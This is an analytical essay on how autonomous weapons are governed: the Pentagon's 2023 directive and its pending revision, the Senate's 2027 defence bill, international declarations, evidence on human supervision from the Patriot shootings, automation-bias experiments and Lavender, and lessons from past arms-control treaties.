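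The directive distinguishes three levels of autonomy. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects its own targets while someone watches and can stop it. Other autonomous weapons need no such supervision. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) would update these levels rather than replace them.

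At every level, the design must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, pointed out that neither version explains what "appropriate" means. The directive itself, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets some requirements that give the phrase some meaning. Testers must have enough confidence that the weapon will work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or request further input from an operator. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls, see its status and switch its functions on and off.

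These requirements do not oblige a person to approve each target. A commander could exercise "appropriate" judgment by choosing a suitable stretch of coast and a one-hour limit, then launching a weapon that finds radar targets on its own. The Cove, an Australian Army professional journal, notes that Britain instead uses "appropriate human oversight", which is no more precise.

The main safeguard is a pair of reviews by senior officials. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon before formal development. Before the armed forces field it, the same officials must approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. An approved weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, mission,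 targets, operating environment or expected enemy countermeasures take it outside what the officials approved.

Four groups of weapons skip this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people in them, or crewed vehicles and ships, against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they target only objects;
- operator-supervised weapons that protect deployed drones and uncrewed vessels, again by targeting only objects;
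- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as jamming.

The Pentagon therefore always requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon that targets people. This is the clearest difference from the position of the ICRC, which would prohibit the weapon. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon office responsible for the policy in 2023, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. He added that it doesn't cover early scientific research. The directive also excludes mines and cyber weapons.

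The deputy secretary of defense can waive one or both rounds of review in cases of urgent military need, according to SOFREP, a military news site. The 2012 version did not allow a waiver of the separate legal review. A waiver makes sense if troops urgently need a new defence against drones, but commanders also have the least time to test new weapons during a war, when they most want them.

Software that recommends targets to people probably falls outside the directive. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system. In 2026, for example, a missile hit a school in Iran and killed 175 people, most of them young girls. The technology scholar Kevin Baker said that Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, had marked the site as a military compound because its information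 was out of date (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). If he is right, a review of the missile alone would not have found the problem.

### The overdue revision

On 19 May 2026 Joni Ernst, chair of a Senate subcommittee on emerging threats, asked whether the Pentagon's rules were keeping up with its plans for autonomous weapons. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, replied that the directive "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief, a national security publication. He cited adversaries' growing abilities and lessons from the war with Iran. His examples were machines that look for mines in the Strait of Hormuz and a space-based interceptor, part of the planned Golden Dome missile shield, that would hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch.

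The 2023 directive doesn't forbid either project. The interceptor would probably fall outside the exemptions for local defence and so need two rounds of approval, but nobody would have to approve each shot. If the directive is an obstacle, it is because reviews take time. Michael holds one of the offices that must approve a weapon before development, which lets him see any delay up close and gives him a reason to dislike it.

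President Trump ordered an update to the 2023 text on 5 June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, and required a review every year after that. No new version had been published by early December, so the 2023 text seems to be still in force, though the Pentagon could have replaced it without telling the public.

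The memorandum does not make clear what a new version would contain. It tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also requires military AI to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor a system and take corrective action. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign policy institute, notes that the memorandum makes the chain of command accountable for the use of AI and gives no role to an external regulator. Small Wars Journal (2026) carried an article in which Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor at Caucasus International University, told reporters that the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or "quietly" revise such directives without asking Congress.

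Some evidence suggests that the Pentagon doesn't always follow its own guidance. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, described in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four officials said their project's requirements didn't align with the department's responsible-AI tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The office that teaches staff about the tenets had filled three of its ten posts by February.

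The sample is small and includes tools that aren't weapons, and some projects were at an early stage. The tenets come from a 2021 memo, which carries less authority than a directive. Still, the survey gives reason for caution about relying on internal policy. Most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, but they had few people to help them, and nobody outside the department could make them go further.

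### The Senate's text for the 2027 defence bill

Congress could turn the directive into law through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets defence policy. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft for 2027 in June 2026. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the draft's section on autonomy largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted into the base text.

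The committee's text repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility". NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the text doesn't define human judgment. But the text does require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or terminate its operation, and take manual control through a fail-safe. These requirements are stricter than the directive's and close to the ICRC's proposed supervision requirement, and they would create the same military disadvantage when an enemy jams communications.

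Each system would also have to keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. After a wrongful strike, an investigator could find out whether the sensors misread the scene, the target profile was too broad, or an officer chose the wrong area. The Senate text is stronger on this point than the one the expert group agreed in Geneva, because negotiators there removed traceability from the final version.

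The text would write the existing senior review into law and set criteria for testing. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to check that weapons work as expected in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy. However, Liang notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. A new repository would collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Reports of near misses could be the most useful because they can reveal a fault before it kills anyone, but only if units report honestly on weapons they want to keep.

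Finally, the text would ban the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Congress had already adopted a softer position in the defence act for 2025. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* summarizes it as a statement of policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the need for positive human action to carry out a president's decision. The new ban would be firmer, but it wouldn't cover a launch ordered because an AI system had wrongly reported incoming missiles, since the president would still have made the decision. The committee also left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons.

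The text does not oppose autonomous weapons, and the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Senator Mark Kelly, whose proposals went into the text, presented it as a way to keep people responsible for lethal force. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer write that the text would effectively override Trump's order to revise the directive. This is partly true, since a new directive couldn't go below the law's minimum, but the Pentagon could still decide what level of judgment is appropriate.

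The bill's prospects are uncertain. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm's briefing, the committee approved its version by 18 votes to 9, but a motion to begin debate in the full Senate failed in July, with 50 votes in favour and 46 against. The House passed its own version the same month, 216 to 212. That version would require the Pentagon to consider many of the same subjects when it updates the directive, but would give it more discretion. As of 17 November, staff from the two committees were negotiating a compromise.

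If Congress doesn't pass a final bill by 3 January 2027, both versions lapse. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and Reed, who co-wrote the Senate language, is in line to chair the committee that would draft the next bill, so the language would have a good chance of returning. But the new majorities are well short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto, so any law would need Trump's consent or many Republican votes.

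### The Autonomous Warfare Command and its budget

While Congress debated rules for autonomous weapons, the Pentagon reorganized itself to buy and use far more of them. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer on 30 September 2026 (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November. Officials were to consult Congress about the command's powers by the end of December and send Trump their choice of commander by 7 January. The command should begin operating by 1 October 2027.

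It is unclear how much of this requires Congress to act. Vincent writes that a statute must authorize a new combatant command. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* states that the president can create one under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days. It adds that the Senate must still confirm the commander, and that the special budget and buying powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress doesn't act. The Senate bill would authorize a similar command with more limited buying powers, but Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported in early December that support for it was doubtful.

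Funding is also uncertain. Ernst told the May hearing that the Pentagon's request for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops and fields drones, would rise from $225 million in 2026 to $55 billion in 2027. Congress had not approved a full-year budget by mid-November, and until it does, the Pentagon generally can't start new programmes.

Even a fraction of that sum would strain the directive's review process. Three senior officials can examine a few weapons closely, but they can't do the same for hundreds of designs whose software changes every month. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes the project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, as wanting "a system built to adapt at scale". Under the 2023 text, a substantial change to a weapon's algorithms can require two more rounds of approval. The Pentagon will probably have to enlarge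 the reviewing staff, widen the exemptions, or approve families of weapons at once. The last option could work if officials set firm limits on what an update may change.

A recent memo on defences against drones suggests there is pressure to approve weapons quickly. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that lawyers should finish their reviews of these weapons within ten days of receiving the information they need, and that commanders should count delay as a risk. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. These rules are reasonable for a jammer that protects a base, but they make refusal harder than approval, which would be dangerous for weapons that hunt people.

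### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

The United States has tried to spread its approach abroad without a treaty. It launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, and about 30 other states had endorsed a revised version by that November. The declaration resembles the directive. Endorsing states say they will conduct legal reviews, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, test systems throughout their life cycles, train the people who use them, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. The Pentagon's policy chief, Sasha Baker, said the declaration "creates a community for all states to exchange best practices", as quoted by the 315th Airlift Wing.

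Nearly 60 states had endorsed the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy by the end of 2024, which supports the American claim that non-binding rules can spread quickly. But China, Russia and India had not, and no body checks whether the states that endorsed it have changed anything. The revised version also dropped the first version's commitment to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

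The declaration was introduced at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea organized in The Hague. About 60 states, including the United States and China, supported a general call to action there. At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, a similar number endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action", but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final document, and the United States and China did not.

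That result weakens the American case more than its critics' arguments do. The main argument for voluntary rules is that they attract states that would never join a treaty. In A Coruña, the two largest military powers declined to endorse even a non-binding text. Nine months later, the United States asked the CCW for five more years of work on another one.

### Armed police and private robots

Humanitarian law applies only in armed conflict. Human rights law and ordinary criminal law govern weapons used elsewhere, such as a police robot at a siege or a gun turret that guards a warehouse. The UN's 1990 principles on police use of firearms allow officers to kill intentionally only when this is strictly unavoidable to protect life, and normally require a warning first. A machine that fires when its sensor readings match a profile could hardly meet this test, which depends on whether a particular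 person is about to kill someone.

In July 2016, after a gunman shot dead five police officers in Dallas, police killed him with an explosive charge carried by a bomb-disposal robot that an officer controlled. San Francisco's supervisors voted in November 2022 to let their police use robots to kill in extreme cases, then reversed the decision a week later after protests. The matter had come into public view because a 2021 California law requires elected officials to approve police policies on military equipment. North Dakota has banned lethal weapons on police drones since 2015, but not less-lethal ones such as tear gas. Rules like these mainly concern whether police may arm a robot, and would need additions to cover robots that choose their own targets.

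Private owners face stricter limits. Since 2018, federal law has prohibited Americans from flying a drone with a dangerous weapon attached unless the Federal Aviation Administration authorizes it. Boston Dynamics and five other robot makers pledged in 2022 not to arm their general-purpose robots, though the pledge doesn't bind their competitors.

Courts ruled on privately owned autonomous weapons long before drones existed. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), the Iowa Supreme Court upheld damages against a couple whose rigged shotgun had badly injured a burglar's leg. They had set it to fire at anyone who opened a bedroom door in their empty farmhouse. The court reasoned that owners may not use a device to inflict deadly force they couldn't lawfully inflict in person, and that nobody may shoot a trespasser merely to protect property. The same reasoning would probably cover a sentry robot, even one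 with excellent cameras.

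## Does a human supervisor keep control of an autonomous weapon?

Supporters and opponents of a treaty both count on people to keep autonomous weapons within the law. The ICRC wants a supervisor who can switch the weapon off in time, the Pentagon's directive asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the expert group's elements call for "control and human judgment". These standards are useful only if people can meet them, and accidents, experiments and recent wars provide some evidence on whether they can.

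### Three forms of supervision

People can supervise a weapon by approving each attack, by watching it and stopping it when something goes wrong, or by setting limits before launch. Engineers call the first in-the-loop control and the second on-the-loop control.

Many people take human control to mean that a person must approve each attack before the weapon fires, although strictly speaking such a weapon isn't autonomous. The reviewer needs enough time for every decision, authority to refuse, and information beyond the machine's own recommendation. Without that information, the reviewer can check little more than whether the recommendation is complete. If the reviewer is too slow, the weapon doesn't fire, which protects civilians but could allow a ship it is defending to be sunk.

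A supervised autonomous weapon fires unless someone stops it. The supervisor has to notice a problem, understand it and act before impact. Suppose the software mistakes an airliner for a missile 25 seconds away. A supervisor who takes ten seconds to become suspicious, ten to check and five to press the button has run out of time. The supervisor must also have a working link to the weapon and the authority to stop it without asking a superior.

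Limits set in advance restrict what the weapon may attack, where, and for how long. They need no radio link or quick reactions, and a commander can spend hours deciding them. But the commander has to predict who will be in the area later, and can't respond to anything that changes after launch unless someone is also supervising the weapon.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The US Army's Patriot, which shoots down aircraft and missiles, can work in either of the first two ways. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorizes the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley 2017), by an Army psychologist who had worked with the system for more than 35 years, describes what happened when the Army came to rely on the automatic mode. The engagement rules for that mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles at the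 edge of space. Patriot works lower down, among aircraft, where misidentification is much more likely.

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. The software had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Two days later, according to SpaceNews, a battery locked on to an American F-16. The F-16's pilot mistook the battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it. The following week a Patriot destroyed a US Navy F-18 and killed its pilot.

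To prevent a repeat of the first accident, commanders had left the batteries in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so that someone would take a second look before anything fired. Then radar interference produced a false track that resembled a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the officer only meant to prepare, but didn't know, or had forgotten, that the batteries under him were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for a ballistic missile, found none, and hit the F-18.

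An Army board recommended a reprimand because the officer had not aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The officer had the authority to stop the attack, but he misunderstood what his order would do. A rule requiring human approval would have made no difference, because he had in effect given that approval.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, compared the accidents with the number of flights. Patriots engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles during the campaign, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The two mistaken shootings amount to roughly one in 20,000 flights, but they were also two of the Patriots' 11 engagements, the 18% that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. When friendly flights outnumber enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, even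 very rare errors make up a large share of the alarms, so an operator who trusts every alarm will usually be right but will sometimes kill a friendly pilot.

The board found that the equipment for telling friend from foe had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Batteries also received little information from other radars. The operating rules were largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* explains that the Army had expected heavy missile attacks, which would have required fast, autonomous responses. The settings suited that expected war, and nobody changed them enough when the real one turned out differently, which is a risk with limits set in advance too.

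The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. Hawley is less hopeful, because he thinks people are very bad at watching a machine that almost always works. Michael Vane, the general who commanded the Army's air defence centre, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The Army has since taught crews to question the system, but Hawley reports that similar mistakes still occur in tests when crews meet situations they haven't trained for. He doesn't reject automatic fire altogether, because he accepts that a large salvo of ballistic missiles would overwhelm operators who insisted on close control.

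The political scientist Jeffrey Ding puts more weight on how armed forces buy and develop their software. His *Machine Failing* (2024) covers the Patriot shootings and the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people aboard. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) uses the *Vincennes* to illustrate the danger of trusting a machine too little. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that reading.

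Ding's explanation is compatible with Hawley's. Designers decide what a supervisor sees and how clearly the screen shows which mode the weapon is in, and vigilance can't make up for a display that leaves out the crucial fact. Negotiators therefore weakened the expert group's final text when they removed the design and development of weapons from it.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability justifies. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when there is good reason to follow it.

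*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After some practice, each person saw ten pictures of partly hidden aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to say whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, people then received advice, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested.

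People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% for those with a moderate amount, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Confidence also mattered, as people who got every practice picture wrong switched more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those who got them all right.

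These figures include cases where people were right to switch to the machine's answer, so they measure deference rather than error. The differences are modest, but they suggest that a short introduction to AI could leave operators more deferential than no training.

Kahn and her co-authors repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 US Army cadets at West Point. They compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%. These rates include rounds in which the advice was right, so they understate how often people followed wrong advice when they received it. For rounds with wrong advice only, the researchers' statistical model estimated rates of about 8% and 18%.

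The cadets also took testing into account, switching in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively and in 4.6% when it had not. The public hardly distinguished between the two. This is encouraging, but the comparison can't show that training caused the difference, because West Point selects its students, the cadets were better at the task to begin with, and the public had taken the survey three years earlier.

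Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This figure probably overstates how much people distrust AI. The cadets' rate is based on 516 trials, which is close to the number of all easier rounds in which they received AI advice (236 cadets, five rounds each, AI advice in about 44% of them). If those are the same rounds, the 45% includes cadets who had already given the right answer and kept it.

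The biggest limitation of these experiments is that they don't resemble a long watch over a reliable weapon. The advice in them was often wrong, which keeps people alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016) that found people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate. Supervisors may therefore pay less attention to a better weapon. The experiments also tested only whether people follow bad advice, not whether they notice threats the machine has missed. Other recent research on the American military, including a 2025 survey experiment by Paul Lushenko, deals mainly with how far officers trust AI in principle, and they may behave differently when they have seven seconds to decide.

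### What is known from recent wars

A UN panel of experts reported in March 2021 that forces allied with Libya's government had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones against retreating fighters the year before. The panel wrote that these drones could attack without a data link to an operator, which it called a "fire, forget and find" capability. But it did not establish that any drone had operated this way or killed anyone while doing so. The manufacturer, STM, said that the drone cannot attack unless an operator presses the button. Although the report is reasonable evidence that the drones were programmed to attack without a data link, it is weak evidence that one of them carried out the first killing by an autonomous weapon.

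In Ukraine, both sides use drones that complete an attack by themselves after a pilot picks the target, because jamming often cuts the link in the last seconds. There is much less evidence of drones that choose their own targets. In June 2026 a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry told New Scientist that ten AI-controlled drones with no link to an operator had killed a couple of Russian soldiers about two years earlier. Ukraine's military intelligence said in 2025 that Russia's V2U drone was designed to search for and select targets. A fully autonomous Russian weapon also allegedly killed three people in 2026. No independent evidence confirms either set of deaths, and both sides have reasons to exaggerate, either to sell drones or to accuse the enemy.

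The maker of the Ukrainian drones reportedly said of the area they search, "Everything it sees will be killed." If that is accurate, people had limited where the drones could attack but not what they could attack. This might be lawful over a trench line that civilians left long ago, but it would be indiscriminate in a village.

The evidence from the 2026 war with Iran concerns software that recommends targets, so it bears on the approval of individual attacks. Citing Bloomberg, Kahn and colleagues write that the Maven system gave American commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days, which helped them strike thousands of targets quickly. Before the war, an Army corps using Maven with 20 people had performed about as well as a targeting cell with more than 2,000 support staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Some of the work eliminated must have been clerical, and losing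 it does no harm. But some of those 2,000 people could also notice when a record was out of date, and Kevin Baker blames an out-of-date record for the missile strike on an Iranian school. No public source says how long officers spent on each target.

### The dispute over Lavender

The most detailed claims about approval under pressure come from Gaza. Yuval Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who described a program, Lavender, that marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. One officer said he usually spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a bombing, mainly to make sure the person was male. The army reportedly approved targets this way knowing that about 10% of the listings were errors. According to Ynetnews, that figure came from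 the intelligence unit's own random sampling.

The Israeli army (IDF) denied this account in a statement to the Guardian. It said it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict who is one, and described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. According to the statement, analysts must examine each target independently, and an entry in the database does not make someone eligible for attack.

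Many outlets repeated Abraham's figures, but that is not independent confirmation. Fortune (2024) said it couldn't verify the officers' claims, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concluded that nobody could fully assess them without access to the army's systems. Citing later Washington Post reporting, Kahn and colleagues consider the account of reviews lasting seconds likely incorrect. They attribute how the army used Lavender to the level of confidence commanders had decided to accept.

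The denial describes what army directives require, which may differ from what officers did in October 2023. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observed that the army does not seem to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*, which relays the Guardian's interviews, quotes an officer who said he had "zero added-value as a human". The officers spoke anonymously about their own conduct and had no obvious reason to make it sound worse, but a handful of accounts can't establish how the whole army worked.

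All three reported numbers (37,000 people, 10% errors and 20 seconds) are disputed, and 37,000 was the list's peak size, not the number of people attacked. The numbers are still useful for working out how much work real review would take.

If one listing in ten was wrong, the list contained 3,700 people who did not belong on it. The time needed to check everyone depends on the length of each check:

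| | 20 seconds each | Ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Total review time | about 206 hours | about 6,167 hours |
| Twenty reviewers working eight hours a day | 1.3 days | 39 days |

Checking whether the target is male catches only the errors that involve women, so most of the 3,700 would remain. If ten-minute checks caught half of them, they would remove 1,850 people from the list and take 5,961 extra hours, or a little over three hours for each person removed. Reviewers would probably catch fewer than half if they can see only the program's output, and might catch more if they can read the underlying intelligence.

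An army doesn't need to spend 39 days reviewing the whole list before it attacks anyone on it. At 100 strikes a day, ten-minute checks would take about 17 hours of work daily, which three reviewers could manage. On these figures, the workload wouldn't force an army to limit each check to 20 seconds.

### Which legal wordings the evidence supports

Limits on targets, area and duration have the best support, because people can take their time and consult a map when setting them. The ICRC's second tier and the Pentagon's directive already rely on such limits. The Patriot accidents show why they should expire quickly. A commander who has to renew them every few hours has a reason to check whether most aircraft in the area are now friendly.

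The ICRC's requirement that a supervisor be able to intervene in time is also sound, provided that someone tests whether supervisors can. Weapon reviewers could put ordinary crews through realistic trials, at the end of a long shift and with a rare false alarm, and measure how often they stop the weapon before impact. If crews usually fail, the army should not count supervision as a safeguard for that weapon and should set tighter limits on its use instead. The similar requirement in the Senate's draft needs the same test. Otherwise it could mean as little in practice as "positive human control", a standard that American air defences have had to meet for about two decades. Hawley writes that no one ever clearly defined that standard, and that it can amount to little more than having "a warm body" at the controls.

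The phrases "appropriate levels of human judgment" and "control and human judgment" don't overstate how much control people have, but they rule out very little. Under the expert group's text, people can exercise control directly or indirectly, through measures taken before or during a weapon's use. All three forms of supervision fit that description, and so might ordering a drone to kill everything in a square kilometre. An earlier draft from May 2025 was more specific on one point, with a request that states "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". The West Point results modestly support training as a way to do this.

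The promise that a human will approve every strike is the most likely to mislead the public, because it sounds like the strongest safeguard but can be met with a signature. It means little without a minimum time for each review, access to the underlying intelligence, and protection for officers who refuse. Armies should also record how often reviewers reject a target. If a system is wrong about one target in ten and its reviewers reject one in a hundred, they miss at least nine out of ten of its errors.

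## Would limits on autonomous weapons hold?

Limits on a weapon's targets, area and duration protect civilians only if armies keep to them in wartime, when breaking them is most tempting. Armies have respected some earlier weapons limits for decades and dropped others as soon as a war began. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) compares cases from the medieval Church's ban on crossbows to the treaty on cluster munitions. It concludes that a limit succeeds if states want it and it is feasible.

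States want to limit a weapon when it seems more horrible than useful, but they give more weight to usefulness. Nuclear weapons cause far worse suffering than gas, but the nuclear powers have kept them because nothing else is as effective. A limit is workable if it is clear what the limit forbids, armies can obey it in combat, each side can see whether the other is cheating, and few states have to agree.

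Scharre and Lamberth found that it makes little difference whether an agreement is legally binding. If so, what the text prohibits matters more than whether it is binding, a question the CCW's parties put off until 2028. But binding treaties have made states pass national laws and destroy their stockpiles, which is harder to achieve with a declaration.

### Lasers, gas, germs, mines and cluster bombs

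The CCW's 1995 ban on blinding lasers has no inspections, and Scharre and Lamberth report that no army has fielded such a weapon, although many could build one. The ban covers only lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. Armies give up very little, because they may still use "dazzlers" that blind a soldier temporarily. Cheating would probably be discovered too, because blinded soldiers would arrive at hospitals with distinctive injuries. Injuries would not reveal the use of autonomous drones, which cause the same wounds as piloted ones.

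Gas is more useful than a blinding laser, since even the threat of it forces the enemy to fight in masks. But the main powers in the Second World War did not use it against opponents who could retaliate with gas. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 went further by banning possession and creating an inspectorate. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes how inspectors visit declared sites, test samples and audit trade and facility records. In 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the stockpiles that members had declared.

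The system works less well against weapons that a state doesn't declare. Any member can request a surprise "challenge inspection" of another, but none has taken place, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). Syria joined in 2013, gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and used sarin again in 2017. Its forces also dropped chlorine, which a state may lawfully own for purifying water. Investigators established that Syria was responsible only after people had died.

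The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans possession too, but has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union helped to negotiate it, then secretly expanded its own programme to tens of thousands of employees, using a civilian pharmaceutical organization, Biopreparat, as cover. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed infected meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. The ban was clear and the weapon was horrible, but outsiders couldn't see the cheating because equipment that grows anthrax looks much like equipment that makes vaccines. Negotiators later drafted an inspection system, which the United States rejected in 2001 on the grounds that it would miss cheating and expose commercial and military secrets. Both objections apply more strongly to inspections of a weapon's software.

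States first regulated how armies could use landmines. A CCW protocol of 1980 let armies lay mines near towns if, for example, they marked the minefield. Many ignored it, and by the mid-1990s more than 110 million mines lay in 68 countries. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 replaced these conditions with a complete ban on using, making, stockpiling or transferring anti-personnel mines. Its members have since destroyed more than 55 million of them, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Global Rift adds that the major powers outside the treaty also largely avoided using the mines for years, but this overstates Russia's restraint, since its forces laid them in Chechnya.

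The 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, follows the design of the mine treaty. Both state a simple rule and put the exceptions in the definitions. The mine treaty allows anti-vehicle mines. The cluster treaty allows munitions with fewer than ten bomblets if each one weighs more than four kilograms, seeks a single target and can destroy itself. Australia insisted on wording that let it keep an anti-tank shell. Fewer states joined the cluster treaty than the mine treaty, and Russia, Syria and Saudi Arabia have used cluster munitions, but as of 2022 no party to the treaty had done so.

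This history suggests that the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people is more likely to hold than its proposed limits on other autonomous weapons. Scharre and Lamberth found that complete bans last better than rules that permit a weapon in some circumstances. Before the Second World War, for example, the naval powers agreed that submarines could sink merchant ships only after ensuring the crew's safety, but the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

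Limits on area and duration resemble the submarine rules, although they are also the limits commanders can best apply. Building them into the weapon's design could strengthen them. Scharre and Lamberth think complicated rules are more viable when they govern what states build in peacetime than when they govern conduct in war. A treaty could therefore require every autonomous weapon to shut itself down after a fixed time, instead of relying on each commander to set a limit.

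### The withdrawals of 2025

In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. The Baltic states' withdrawals took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February. In March 2025 Lithuania had become the first state to leave the cluster munitions treaty.

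All five border Russia, which never joined either treaty. They cited the "security situation in our region", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, said his country faced no immediate military threat but had a long border with a state outside the treaty and had seen how that state fights. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, objected that such treaties exist to govern conduct in war, so states undermine them by complying in peacetime and leaving when danger appears (both quoted by the Russian news outlet RBC).

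Ukraine could not leave because a withdrawal does not take effect while the departing state is at war, so it announced that it was suspending the treaty. The campaigners' annual report, *Landmine Monitor 2026*, calls the suspension unlawful and states that Ukraine has been making and using anti-personnel mines, some of them 3D-printed or dropped from drones. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) relays these findings and the plans of two countries that left. Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million mines from its own manufacturers, and Finland plans to start producing one million in 2028. Lithuania expects to spend hundreds of millions of euros, according to UNN's *Finland officially withdrew from the Ottawa Convention*.

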